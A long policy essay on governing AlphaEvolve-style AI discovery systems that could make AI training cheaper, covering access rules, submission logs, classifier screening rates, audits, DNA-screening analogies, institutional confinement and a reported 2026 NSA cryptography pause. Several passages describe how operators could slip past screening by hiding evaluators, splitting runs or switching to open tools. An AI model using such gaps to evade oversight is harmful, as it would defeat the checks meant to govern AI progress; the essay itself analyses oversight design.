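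Google has used much broader wording in the past. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred users of some earlier services from using them to develop any machine-learning models or related technology. That restriction would have ruled out Klarna's work if it had applied to AlphaEvolve. By April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited only the development of models that compete with the service. The broader restriction is hard to reconcile with selling AI tools to companies that build AI.

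The service terms also bar Google from training its models on customers' data without their permission, and Google counts the output of generative services as customer data. The earlier worry that records of harmless runs could help train the next Gemini therefore applies mainly to Google's own runs and those of customers who give permission.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity and biology

Owners of AI models with dangerous skills have relied much more on rules about who may use them. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for their teams, to get fewer refusals when doing defensive security work. Users still may not create malware, steal data or test systems without permission.

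Anthropic was more selective in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It initially offered the model through Project Glasswing to a group of large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and to about forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

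In the same month, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model. OpenAI at first limited access to approved business customers in the United States, for legitimate research under proper oversight. Carter and Butchello recommend a similar policy for the riskiest biological tools.

All of these programmes have rules about both who gets access and for what purpose. Using both makes sense in security because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, which is where a program is vulnerable, and the requester's identity provides information that the request lacks. A bank that wants to patch its own software is much less worrying than a stranger who won't give a name.

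A test of legitimacy provides a different kind of information when the objective is relevant to AI. A well-known AI laboratory would pass any such test because it has a registered address, professional engineers and an obvious reason for wanting a faster kernel. It would also save far more computing than an anonymous hobbyist with the same kernel. A programme that copied the usual tests would therefore admit the operators who add most to AI progress and keep out those who add least.

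Reviewers would have to ask applicants other questions, such as how much computing power they use to train models and whether they would accept limits on what they submit. A university group that studies sphere packing could answer both in a sentence. This vetting might also be fairer than the usual kind to newcomers and researchers at poor institutions, who rarely have large training budgets.

### A draft rule on AI-relevant objectives

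The following draft is a construction for testing the idea, not any company's policy.

1. An objective is covered if the evaluator measures the cost or speed of training or running a general-purpose AI model, or any part of one. It is also covered if the operator expects to use the solution to reduce that cost.
2. Before the search, the operator estimates the largest share of any AI developer's yearly computing that the solution could save. Related runs count together.
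3. If the share is above 0.1%, a reviewer who does not work for the operator must approve the search and deduct the expected saving from an annual allowance.
4. An operator who wants to use a result from any other search for this purpose must apply first.
5. The rule applies to the owner as well as to customers.

The draft is narrower than the definition of an AI-relevant objective used so far, because it covers only general-purpose models. Schrödinger's molecular networks would be exempt, and so would Klarna's model if it only handles financial data. Without this limit, the reviewer would have to examine many of the machine-learning projects in industry for very little benefit.

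**A model-training kernel.** The draft handles this case well. The evaluator for the Gemini kernel measured running time, so the objective is plainly covered. The operator can also work out the largest possible saving before the search starts. It is the kernel's share of training time, which was about 5.3% on one reading of Google's figures. If training Gemini took a fifth of Google's computing, the largest possible saving would be about 1.1% of the total, well above the threshold.

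Optimizing a minor kernel that takes up 0.3% of training time could save at most 0.06% of Google's computing on the same assumption, and would need no approval. Optimizing fifty such kernels could save up to 3%, so the draft counts related runs together. Someone would still have to decide which runs are related, and a laboratory would have an incentive to describe each run as a separate project.

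The draft can let a general compiler improvement through without review even when its effect on AI development exceeds the threshold. Suppose a software company wants its compiler to produce faster code, and the evaluator times 200 ordinary programs, such as databases and web browsers. The search goes ahead because nothing in the submission concerns AI. If the new compiler makes ordinary code 2% faster, an AI developer that spends a tenth of its computing budget on ordinary processors would save 0.2% of the whole budget, which is twice the threshold.

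If the rule instead covered every objective that might save an AI developer more than 0.1%, whatever the operator intended, the reviewer would have to examine most attempts to improve widely used software, because AI developers use compilers, databases and operating systems like everyone else. It seems better to accept that general improvements will also help AI developers, and to limit that benefit where possible. For instance, if the 200 programs included a language model, the reviewer could ask the company to remove it, so that the search would not be rewarded for improvements that help only AI.

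The requirement to apply before reusing a result doesn't help much either. It binds the software company, but not an AI developer who downloads the finished compiler, because that developer never submitted anything.

FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to shorten its warehouse staff's routes by 10.4%, a problem that an access policy can easily allow. Google's problem of assigning computing jobs to machines is much harder to classify. The evaluator measured stranded capacity, not the cost of AI, but the resulting rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing, which Google could use for email, video or training Gemini.

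Read literally, the rule does not cover the search unless Google says it expects to use the capacity for AI. But a company that trains large models can always use spare machines. If two-fifths of the recovered capacity went to AI, that would be 0.28% of Google's computing. The draft therefore needs another sentence saying that any saving of computing counts as AI-relevant if the operator trains general-purpose models on the same machines.

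With that addition, the rule on objectives depends partly on who submits the problem. A haulage company and an AI laboratory could submit identical evaluators and get different access decisions. This makes automatic filtering harder, but it is reasonable because the effects on AI would also differ.

Pebble's project exposes a smaller gap. Its objective was to predict serving speed accurately, so its evaluator could measure a formula's error without timing any new code. An owner who checked only for timing code might miss the project, but would catch it using the part of the draft about what the operator expects, if the operator answered honestly.

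### Operators who go elsewhere

Anyone Google turns away can look to OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve's approach. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points readers to it if they don't want Google's platform. OpenEvolve users don't need anyone to approve their problems, and the developers could not withdraw copies people already have.

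The open systems perform well on at least some problems. OpenEvolve came within a tenth of a percent of AlphaEvolve's result for packing 26 circles in a square. In September 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released another open system, ShinkaEvolve, which found a packing about 0.0001 better than AlphaEvolve's after trying only about 150 programs. Sakana AI also used it for an AI-relevant objective, improving a formula for training language models that divide their work among specialised parts, and did not need an outside owner's permission to do so.

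But circle packing is a fairly easy test. Scoring is quick, and both teams knew that a sum of at least 2.635 was possible because DeepMind had published it. There is no such target for a new chip's kernel, and each test has to be run on the chip. These results are good evidence that the open search loops work, but weaker evidence that they would match AlphaEvolve on a laboratory's most valuable problems.

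Hiverge is one commercial alternative. Its founders are Alhussein Fawzi and Bernardino Romera-Paredes, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaTensor and FunSearch, and the Cambridge mathematician Hamza Fawzi. *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised the money in December 2026 from investors including Nvidia. Customers choose a measure of success, such as speed, throughput or cost, and Hiverge's agents breed competing algorithms and test them against it. The company's markets include high-performance computing, and its best-known project helps Airbus plan which images its satellites should take.

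Hiverge shows that experts can take their expertise elsewhere, whatever rules their old employer adopts. Google's Jeff Dean was one of the company's early backers. But Alhussein Fawzi argues that the greatest economic value lies in algorithms tailored to individual companies. If so, most of Hiverge's results should be of little use to anyone else, and a satellite planner would add almost nothing to AI progress.

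The usual reply to this objection, that large owners still have better models and more money, has some merit. In a 2025 guide for companies that wanted to build something similar, VentureBeat judged that AlphaEvolve's execution was new but its design was not. Novikov and colleagues found that a stronger language model improves the search. At the earlier rough figure of $1 million for a very heavy search, the roughly $45 million Hiverge has raised in total would pay for only about 45 such searches, even if it spent all the money on them.

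The argument about cost is weaker for ordinary searches. A search the size of Klarna's, with 6,000 candidates, would cost $600 in language-model fees at an assumed 10 cents per candidate. Testing the candidates would cost another $16,000, assuming each test takes ten minutes on eight chips at $2 an hour per chip. AlphaEvolve's customers would also pay for these tests, because they run the evaluator themselves. Money is a barrier mainly when the tests are very expensive, as in training large models, and the companies that can afford those tests can usually build their own search system.

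The quality of the evaluator may also matter more than who owns the loop. InfoQ quotes a practitioner who had studied such systems and thought almost all their reported results depended on very well designed test environments. A skilled kernel team would keep that advantage if it moved to OpenEvolve.

Model quality is a better argument, but it supports a different policy. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are only search loops, and their users can connect them to commercial language models, as Sakana AI did. This largely closes the quality gap, but it makes the operator a customer of the companies that own the models. Those companies could refuse to work on covered objectives, whichever loop sent the request. They would see only individual requests to edit code, not necessarily the evaluator, so they would find it harder than AlphaEvolve's owner to tell what the search was for. Operators could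 still avoid these companies by running an open-weight model on their own machines, usually with some loss of quality.

A rule at Google alone would therefore mostly inconvenience companies that lack the skills or patience to set up another system. The operators who would save the most computing have both, so covering them would take similar rules at several model providers.

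## Logging the problems that are submitted

A rule about objectives, whether Google's or a model provider's, is hard to enforce unless someone records what operators ask for. A log of submissions can help deter misuse, detect it, reconstruct it later, and measure how much of a system's work goes to making AI cheaper. A log that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

A log deters misuse only if operators believe someone will read it. To detect misuse, someone has to read the log quickly, ideally before the search starts. Reconstructing a search is less urgent, but it requires complete records that go back far enough. Google's scheduling rule had been running for over a year when Novikov and colleagues announced it, so an outsider who wanted to know how the search began would have needed records at least that old.

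A log needs the least detail when it is used for measurement. In the simple model, *N* can be read directly from the log, and *s* can be calculated once someone has sorted the entries. If the log also recorded what each search saved, it could provide the first real estimates of *v*₁ and *v*₀. It would include searches that found nothing, which companies rarely publish.

### One submission, field by field

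Google Cloud's developer reference includes a sample submission titled "Sorting Optimization Campaign". Titles can have up to 256 characters and descriptions up to 5,000, but the sample's description is one sentence, "Optimize the custom_heuristic function." An optional background field adds only that the function must work in place, without copying the list. The submission specifies 250 Python programs and a one-day limit on the search.

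The customer also uploads the seed program. AlphaEvolve then sends candidates to the customer's machine, where the evaluator runs each one and returns a score under a name the customer has chosen. In the sample, the name is "latency_performance" and one candidate scores −12.45, with the minus sign making shorter running times score higher. The evaluator can also attach notes, and the note in the sample gives a time of 12.45 milliseconds. The service stores the scores with the full source code of every candidate so the customer can search them later.

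A reviewer could tell from this record that the customer wants to sort lists faster, and could see how long a test takes and how much the search has improved on the seed. But the record doesn't show what is in the lists. A shop might use the function to sort products by price, while an AI company might use it to rank the possible next words in a chatbot's answer. The record also doesn't show which chip ran the test, or whether the number really is a running time.

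| Part of the submission | What a reviewer can learn | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | The purpose, as the customer describes it | Later uses of the result |
| Seed program and candidates | What the code does and which software it relies on | Where the code will run |
| Background material | The hardware or the wider project | Everything, since the field is optional |
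| Names and scores | What the customer says the evaluator measures | How it measures it |
| Notes from the evaluator | Errors and timings | Anything the customer does not send |

The most important missing item is the evaluator, which Google doesn't need to see. In Google's circle-packing tutorial, the scoring function and the check for overlaps are apparently in the same file as the seed program, so Google would receive them anyway. But customers can keep their scoring code in a separate file, and Google Cloud advises them to move data handling and heavy validation code into the evaluator because long prompts distract the language model.

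On the other hand, customers get better results if they are open about the rest. Google Cloud recommends clear names and short comments that explain what each function does and why, because messy code makes the search less effective. Expert hints also improve the results, and would reveal still more. A reviewer who knows the field could therefore probably recognise most training kernels from the code alone. But reviewers are unlikely to catch every operator who disguises a problem or splits it into harmless-looking parts just by reading a log.

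Some honest submissions would still be hard to classify. InfoQ reports that JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, used AlphaEvolve to cut the delay in its code completion by 15 to 20%. A log of the scores would show the delay falling, but whether the objective was relevant to AI depends on whether a language model writes the completions and whether the saving came from the model or from the editor around it.

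Google may have other clues to the objective. "The customer's machines" can be rented from Google, and one of Google's other tutorials covers fine-tuning a language model on a rented cluster of graphics chips. Google could not learn the objective from the bill for such a cluster, but a customer who rents 500 AI chips for the length of a search is unlikely to be working on a problem as small as circle packing.

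### The automatic safety check

AlphaEvolve already screens what customers send. According to Google Cloud, the service can reject a request because of its description, initial code or evaluation metrics, and it refuses requests while the classifier that checks them is unavailable. Another filter checks the prompts for new candidates during the search. If it blocks a prompt, the service drops the candidate without notifying the customer, whose evaluator may then wait indefinitely for something to test.

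The check enforces rules like the ban on breaking cryptography. Google could presumably train it to detect AI-relevant objectives too, because it already reads most of what a human reviewer would want to read. But like a human reviewer, it might not see the evaluator's code, which need not be included in the submission.

Its way of refusing would be a worse problem, because it would drop candidates silently, without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. Honest people need both when they can break a rule by accident. A customer trying to break into a bank knows why the service might refuse, but one speeding up a sorting function may not know that the function matters to AI.

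Customers can't easily do the screening themselves. Google sells a tool called Model Armor that checks the prompts a company's staff send to AI models and the answers they get, but Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve does not support it.

### Which logging rules apply to AlphaEvolve

A check that refuses a request may not leave a record that anyone can study. Google Cloud has separate rules on logging for abuse monitoring, which vary by model and customer contract.

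| Models | What Google logs | Longest retention | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google models | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity | 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are not logged by default |
| "Google Frontier Models", currently a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work | Prompts and responses, at Google's discretion | 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review by default |
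| "Advanced AI" from other companies, such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Some projects, if the model's provider approves |

None of these rules mentions AlphaEvolve, so which one applies has to be inferred. AlphaEvolve offers only Google's own models, which rules out the last row. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* record that Gemini 4 Argon was added on 13 October, but the list of supported models does not include its cybersecurity version. The rule for ordinary models covers all of Google's "Generative AI Services", which Google Cloud defines to include any generally available generative AI feature. AlphaEvolve has been generally available since July, so it is very likely that the ordinary rule applies and that Google logs a customer's prompts only when a classifier finds them suspicious.

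This log would be of little use for controlling AI-relevant objectives. Google may use it only to check whether a customer has broken its acceptable use policy or its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Speeding up a training kernel does not suggest a violation of either policy, so most such submissions would never enter the log, and a reviewer who came across one would have no reason to act on it.

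The exemption for customers with a master agreement makes this problem worse. These customers, who have a separate contract in place of Google's standard online terms, are probably the larger companies. If so, the log leaves out many of the operators who could save the most computing.

Ninety days is also a short time for reconstructing what happened, but it is an improvement on July 2025, when Google Cloud kept these prompts for no more than 30 days and let customers ask to opt out.

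AlphaEvolve keeps the fuller record for the customer, with every candidate and its scores. Google can't treat it as a research archive. Under the July 2026 version of its service terms, Google Cloud needs the customer's permission to store output outside the customer's account, or to store prompts there for longer than it needs to produce the output. It is less clear how long the record lasts. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives a seven-day limit for the session data of two other agents, one of which finds and fixes software flaws, but gives no figure for AlphaEvolve.

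A company might also want to know what its own engineers submit. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* describes logs that include the text of prompts only if an administrator has turned that on. The types of request it lists do not include AlphaEvolve's. IT Brief New Zealand adds that the company must separately turn on data access logs for the Discovery Engine interface, which serves AlphaEvolve. So a company may not have a convenient list of the problems it has submitted.

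### How well screening could work

Suppose an owner looked for AI-relevant objectives by running a classifier on every submission. The numbers below are illustrative. A submission is a whole search, however many programs it generates.

Operators make 10,000 submissions in a year, of which 200 (2%) are AI-relevant. The classifier catches 180 (90%) of these and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. Of the 670 submissions it flags, only 180 (about 27%) are AI-relevant.

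An owner who refused every flagged submission would therefore turn away 490 harmless problems to stop 180 AI-relevant ones. Having people read the flagged submissions would be much better. At half an hour each, this would take 335 hours, or about two months of one person's time, which a company like Google could easily spare. Half an hour may not be enough when the evaluator is missing, though, and the reviewer would often have to write to the customer and wait for a reply.

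The low figure of 27% comes mostly from the rarity of AI-relevant submissions. If *t* is the share of AI-relevant submissions that the classifier catches and *f* is the share of the others that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*s*·*t* / (*s*·*t* + (1 − *s*)·*f*).

The owner can raise this by looking where *s* is high. Suppose 500 of the submissions come from companies that train large models, including 100 of the 200 AI-relevant ones. Applied only to this group, the same classifier flags 90 submissions correctly and 20 wrongly, so 82% of its flags are correct and reading them takes 55 hours. Knowing who the customer is helps more here than a better classifier would. This approach leaves out the other 100 AI-relevant submissions, but those come from operators with much less training to make cheaper.

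Measuring the share of AI-relevant work is a different task, and the raw number of flags is a bad guide to it. The classifier flags 6.7% of submissions when the true share is 2%. If *q* is the share it flags, the owner can correct for its errors:

*s* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the owner thought the classifier's rate of wrong flags was 6% when it was really 5%, the same 6.7% would give an estimate of 0.8%, less than half the true figure.

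Reading a random sample is safer. Among 500 submissions chosen at random, a reviewer would expect to find about ten that are AI-relevant, which would put the true share between roughly 1% and 3.6% with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 10%. The sample also takes less reading than the 670 flagged submissions and doesn't depend on the classifier, but the reviewer must be able to recognise an AI-relevant objective from what the customer has sent.

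### Who reads the owner's log

Google's rules on abuse monitoring all concern customers. When Google's own engineers submit a training kernel, Google is the operator, holds the log and gets the savings. Records of these runs probably exist, since AlphaEvolve's database keeps each program with its score. They should be much more informative than the customers' records, because Google has the evaluators. But Google has not said publicly who reads them or how long it keeps them, and the laws on internal use discussed earlier don't appear to require it to keep a list of objectives.

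The easiest remedy is an internal register. The team would enter the evaluator, the purpose and the expected saving before each search, then add the actual saving and whether the company had deployed the result. Managers could then see the total and compare it with any annual allowance. The register would deter very little on its own, because everyone who read it would work for a company that wants cheaper computing. It would still be worth having, because any later inspection would need these records.

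An outside auditor could read the register confidentially, but would need some assurance that it was accurate and complete. Accuracy is easier to assure than completeness. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The owner could send the auditor the hash of each evaluator on the day the search starts. If the auditor later asked to see the evaluator, they could recalculate its hash to confirm that nobody had altered the file since.

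A hash does not reveal searches that the owner left out of the register. An auditor could check for these by comparing the register with the company's computing records. If the registered searches account for 60,000 hours of chip time and the system used 100,000, the owner should explain the other 40,000. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a laboratory will sometimes give outsiders this kind of access to internal data.

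The owner could also publish totals by category, such as training kernels, chip design, data centres and pure mathematics. Anyone could then see whether the share of AI-relevant work was rising, without access to the evaluators. The number of searches alone would be misleading, because one good kernel can save more than a thousand other searches combined. The totals should therefore include the computing each category used and the savings from results the company put into practice.

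The weakness of public totals is that the owner chooses the categories. Google could reasonably list its scheduling rule under data centres, even though some of the capacity the rule recovered may well go to training Gemini. The totals would be much more credible if an auditor checked a sample of the entries behind them. Auditing without public totals would be less satisfactory, because the public would have to take the auditor's word for everything.

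Some recent proposals would provide related information about AI research in general. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends that developers adopt policies on who may use advanced AI inside the company and for what, and share some information about internal use with governments and other selected parties. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies and outside groups track a range of figures, including how researchers spend their time and how much AI research spending goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour.

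A discovery system would be easy to overlook in such figures. A week-long search set up by two engineers hardly affects how researchers spend their time, and the computing it uses would count as capital, like the computing for any other experiment. A register of objectives would show what that computing was for. It would also be much easier to compile than a record of everything general AI agents do in a laboratory, because each search has a definite start and a written evaluator.

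### What DNA synthesis companies do

Companies that make DNA to order have for many years screened the sequences customers send them. A few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If an order matches, a specialist reviews it and may ask the customer how they will use the DNA before the company accepts or refuses the order.

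The consortium's screening protocol requires members to keep their records for at least eight years, over thirty times as long as Google may keep a suspicious prompt. The longer period suits the purpose better because investigators may not learn of a misused sequence until long after the sale.

DNA synthesis companies had to deal with secrecy as well. A sequence can be a customer's most valuable secret, and a public list of dangerous sequences would help people who want to misuse them. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SecureDNA that protects both the customer's sequence and the list. It cuts the order into short fragments and checks each fragment *x* roughly as follows.

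1. The DNA company's computer converts *x* into a number *H*(*x*), raises it to a random secret power *r*, and sends off *H*(*x*)^*r*. Without *r*, nobody can recognise the fragment.
2. Servers that hold a secret key *k* raise this to the power *k* and send back *H*(*x*)^(*rk*).
3. The company's computer removes *r*, which leaves *H*(*x*)^*k*.
4. A database holds *H*(*y*)^*k* for every dangerous fragment *y*. If one of its entries equals *H*(*x*)^*k*, the order contains that fragment.

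Several servers share the key, so none of them can use it alone. The people who run the system don't see the order, and the company doesn't see the list.

A discovery system could borrow some of this by keeping a database of fragments from the best-known AI training software. A match would show that a submission probably concerns AI, because much of the code for training AI models is public and an engineer who wants a faster kernel will often start from it. Google may already do something similar for its "Frontier Models", since Google Cloud says it turns the logs into "anonymized shingles" to analyse patterns of use. In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping fragments.

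The method works better for DNA, however, because biologists can list many of the sequences they are worried about. There is no such list of AI-relevant objectives, and two engineers working independently will write the same evaluator in different ways. Checking submissions for fragments would catch few relevant evaluators except copied ones, and it would flag a lot of harmless work, because people use the same libraries for weather forecasts and molecular simulations.

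A more basic difference is that a DNA company must know a molecule's sequence to make it, so customers have to reveal what needs screening. AlphaEvolve's customers get their product while keeping the evaluator private, so an owner who wanted to screen as thoroughly as a DNA company would first have to change how the service works.

### Trade secrets and inspection

Customers would have good reasons to resist that change. InfoQ points out that local evaluation suits companies with code they cannot share. If Google insisted on seeing every evaluator, it would lose that selling point, and some customers would move to OpenEvolve, where Google would have no logs of their work. AI developers would also object because Google competes with them.

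Laboratories' own evaluators are sensitive too. For example, a rival could learn something about a model Google had not yet released from the matrix sizes in the Gemini kernel's evaluator. A central archive of every laboratory's evaluators would be an obvious target for thieves.

An intermediate option is for the owner to require each customer to send a hash of the evaluator when the search starts, keep the file itself for some years, and show it to an independent reviewer on request. Google would then never receive the code, and the reviewer would read only a few files a year. If a customer lost a file or refused to produce it, the owner could suspend that customer's access.

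Google's customers are already subject to similar inspection clauses. Under the same service terms, Google Cloud may audit companies that use one of its phone verification services to check that they follow its privacy rules. Customers of Looker, a data analysis product, must report their usage in writing if Google's own tools can't confirm it. Customers probably accept these clauses because each covers one product and has a narrow purpose. A clause on evaluators would have to be just as specific.

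It also helps if the people under inspection can see who has looked at their records. Google Cloud's *Enable Access Transparency* describes logs that show customers what Google's staff did when they accessed the customers' content, with some exceptions. A laboratory that opened its register to an auditor could reasonably ask for a similar log of what the auditor did.

Secrecy is a much weaker argument against publishing totals. A laboratory could wait a year to release them and combine categories that contain only a handful of searches, so rivals would learn little about its current plans. If Google can publish AlphaEvolve's best results, it should also be able to publish how many searches it ran to get them.

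## Confining the system to a single institution

Confinement means that only one institution may operate a discovery system, whichever problems it works on. An auditor's job would be much easier because every submission would come from the same organisation. The institution could be a company that keeps the system to itself, as Google did with AlphaEvolve at first. It could also be a government body or an international consortium of several countries, much like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together.

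In a company, managers choose the objectives and answer to shareholders. Officials in a government body answer to ministers and legislators, who may care more about security or prestige than profit. The members of a consortium would have to agree on objectives, which would be slow, but at least one of them might have a reason to reject a proposed objective.

### What confinement could achieve

The case for confinement, also a reconstruction, starts with the number of runs. Running the system less often reduces the side effects of working on harmless problems, while a rule about objectives does little about them. If 10,000 customer runs a year became 300 runs inside one institution, side effects would fall by about 97%, assuming an average run was as likely to have them as before.

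The log would also be complete, because an institution that both owns and operates the system has every evaluator on its own machines, where an inspector could read it. AlphaEvolve's customers, by contrast, can keep their evaluators private.

Finally, fewer people would be in a position to copy the system. This advantage is limited, because customers of a cloud service receive candidate programs, while the language model stays with the owner. Stealing AlphaEvolve's search loop would also be of little use when anyone can download OpenEvolve. A thief would want the Gemini models and the records of past searches, but Google holds those whether or not it has customers, so their safety depends on Google's security. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, notes that the leading AI companies secure and police themselves.

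### When the institution builds AI

All of this leaves open which objectives the institution will choose. A laboratory that builds AI is the operator most likely to choose AI-relevant ones, because it has an enormous computing bill and can measure savings automatically.

Suppose that a laboratory's customers submit 200 AI-relevant problems a year and its own engineers submit 250. Suppose also that an in-house search lowers the cost of AI by ten times as much as a customer's, because the laboratory trains much larger models. Shutting out the customers would then remove 44% of the AI-relevant searches but only about 7% of the savings from them. These numbers are invented, but the share of savings lost would be small whenever a laboratory does far more training than its customers.

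Google's history shows that a system confined to one company can still do AI-relevant work. When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, its scheduling rule had been in production for over a year. During that year, Google had no outside customers for the system, and the public didn't know it existed. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing, which over a year equals two and a half days of the entire fleet's capacity.

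Some of that capacity presumably went to email and video. The Gemini kernel is a clearer case. The same announcement reported its effect on training time as already achieved, so Google's engineers must have chosen that objective during the confined period too.

Other companies couldn't use the scheduling rule until they knew about it, so it lowered the cost of AI only at Google. The secrecy also gave Google an advantage over its competitors, so people who worry about one company getting far ahead would not welcome it, though people who worry about the pace of the whole industry might.

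### The Genesis Mission

A government body would have no shareholders to please, so it might choose different problems. The nearest thing to a test of this is the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it through its national laboratories.

The order told the Secretary of Energy to propose at least twenty challenges, and the president's science adviser to review the list and work with other agencies to expand it. The department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the Genesis Mission. Officials therefore choose the broad problems, but the scientists who work on them still have to turn each one into objectives that a machine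 can score. A challenge can contain any number of these objectives.

Most of the challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* have little to do with making AI cheaper. The list begins with manufacturing, buildings, biotechnology and critical minerals. But it also includes building better data centres faster, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. Another challenge is advancing the next generation of microelectronics, which Brookhaven National Laboratory describes as a matter of technological leadership, prosperity and national security.

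So a government that could choose almost any scientific problem listed at least two whose solutions would probably make AI cheaper. According to Brookhaven, the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, and AI is its main tool. Cheaper AI would help with all the other challenges. A public institution therefore still has good reasons to choose AI-relevant objectives, though its motive is different.

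The mission isn't an example of confinement either. IFP describes a planned AI platform that would support the 26 challenges and serve the wider scientific community. The Department of Energy's March slides (2026) describe a consortium that gives its members a single point of access to one another's resources and has working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics. A public science programme is supposed to share what it has, so officials would find it hard to justify restricting a useful discovery system to one laboratory.

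### AlphaEvolve on the Frontier supercomputer

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee got early access to AlphaEvolve through Google DeepMind's partnership with the Genesis Mission. The laboratory's researchers used the system on Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach a billion billion calculations per second.

The goal was faster mixed-precision kernels, which do some of their arithmetic with short, less exact numbers to save time and use longer ones where accuracy matters. The programmer has to decide where to use each kind, how to lay out the data in memory and when the parts of the chip should wait for one another. These decisions affect each other, so engineers can't optimize each one separately.

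The search went back and forth between two institutions. Language models in Google's cloud wrote candidate kernels, and Oak Ridge's software compiled each one, ran it on Frontier's AMD graphics chips and checked its results against rules on numerical accuracy. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius give no figure for how much faster the kernels became. They quote Oscar Hernandez Mendoza, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge, who called the work an encouraging first step.

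Oak Ridge's stated purpose was scientific software, but mixed-precision arithmetic is also standard in AI training, and researchers have used Frontier both to train language models and to run scientific simulations. Under the draft rule in the section on access policies, the answer would depend on what else the laboratory does with the machine. A reviewer would need to know which routines the kernels contain and who else will use them.

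A log of this project would be split between its partners. Google could record the candidate programs and their scores, while Oak Ridge had the evaluator and the machine. Putting a public laboratory in charge of the objective therefore doesn't produce the single, complete record that makes confinement attractive. To get such a record, the government would have to own the whole system, including a language model good enough to write the candidates.

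### The cryptography dispute of 2026

In late 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to confine a whole line of mathematical research. The danger is that somebody might break the encryption that protects the internet. The case concerns general models rather than restricted discovery systems and is unrelated to making AI cheaper, but it shows how AI companies respond when a government asks them to leave certain problems alone.

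The discussions began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

According to unnamed sources in a New York Times report, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Faisal also relays a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

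On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now in use. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not announce a pause.

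A day later, Reuters reported, citing sources, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused cryptography work at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, adds that the NSA was considering permanent rules. These might require security clearances for AI company staff doing sensitive work, give the agency the first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' searches for weaknesses. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

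If the Reuters account is right, this is the best evidence so far that an outside body can control which problems an AI laboratory works on. OpenAI's reported instruction is especially relevant because it applied to the company's own researchers, whom customer rules like Google's would not have covered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

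However, the companies had unusually good reasons to agree. The harm was obvious, they would have suffered from it themselves, and none of them earns much from breaking codes. They would resist a request to stop improving training kernels far more strongly, because it would cost them money every month.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research, although she welcomed closer coordination between the laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people who find a weakness should give others time to fix it before publishing. But cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so stopping those attempts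 would leave everyone less sure of what is safe. She also doubts that a few laboratories or a single country can contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian said in the Reuters report that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He expects foreign companies to do whatever research American ones can't.

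The joint statement offers some support for both. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and a third laboratory with a similar model could presumably do the same. The statement leaves open whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would be strong evidence that confining one laboratory's findings has little lasting effect.

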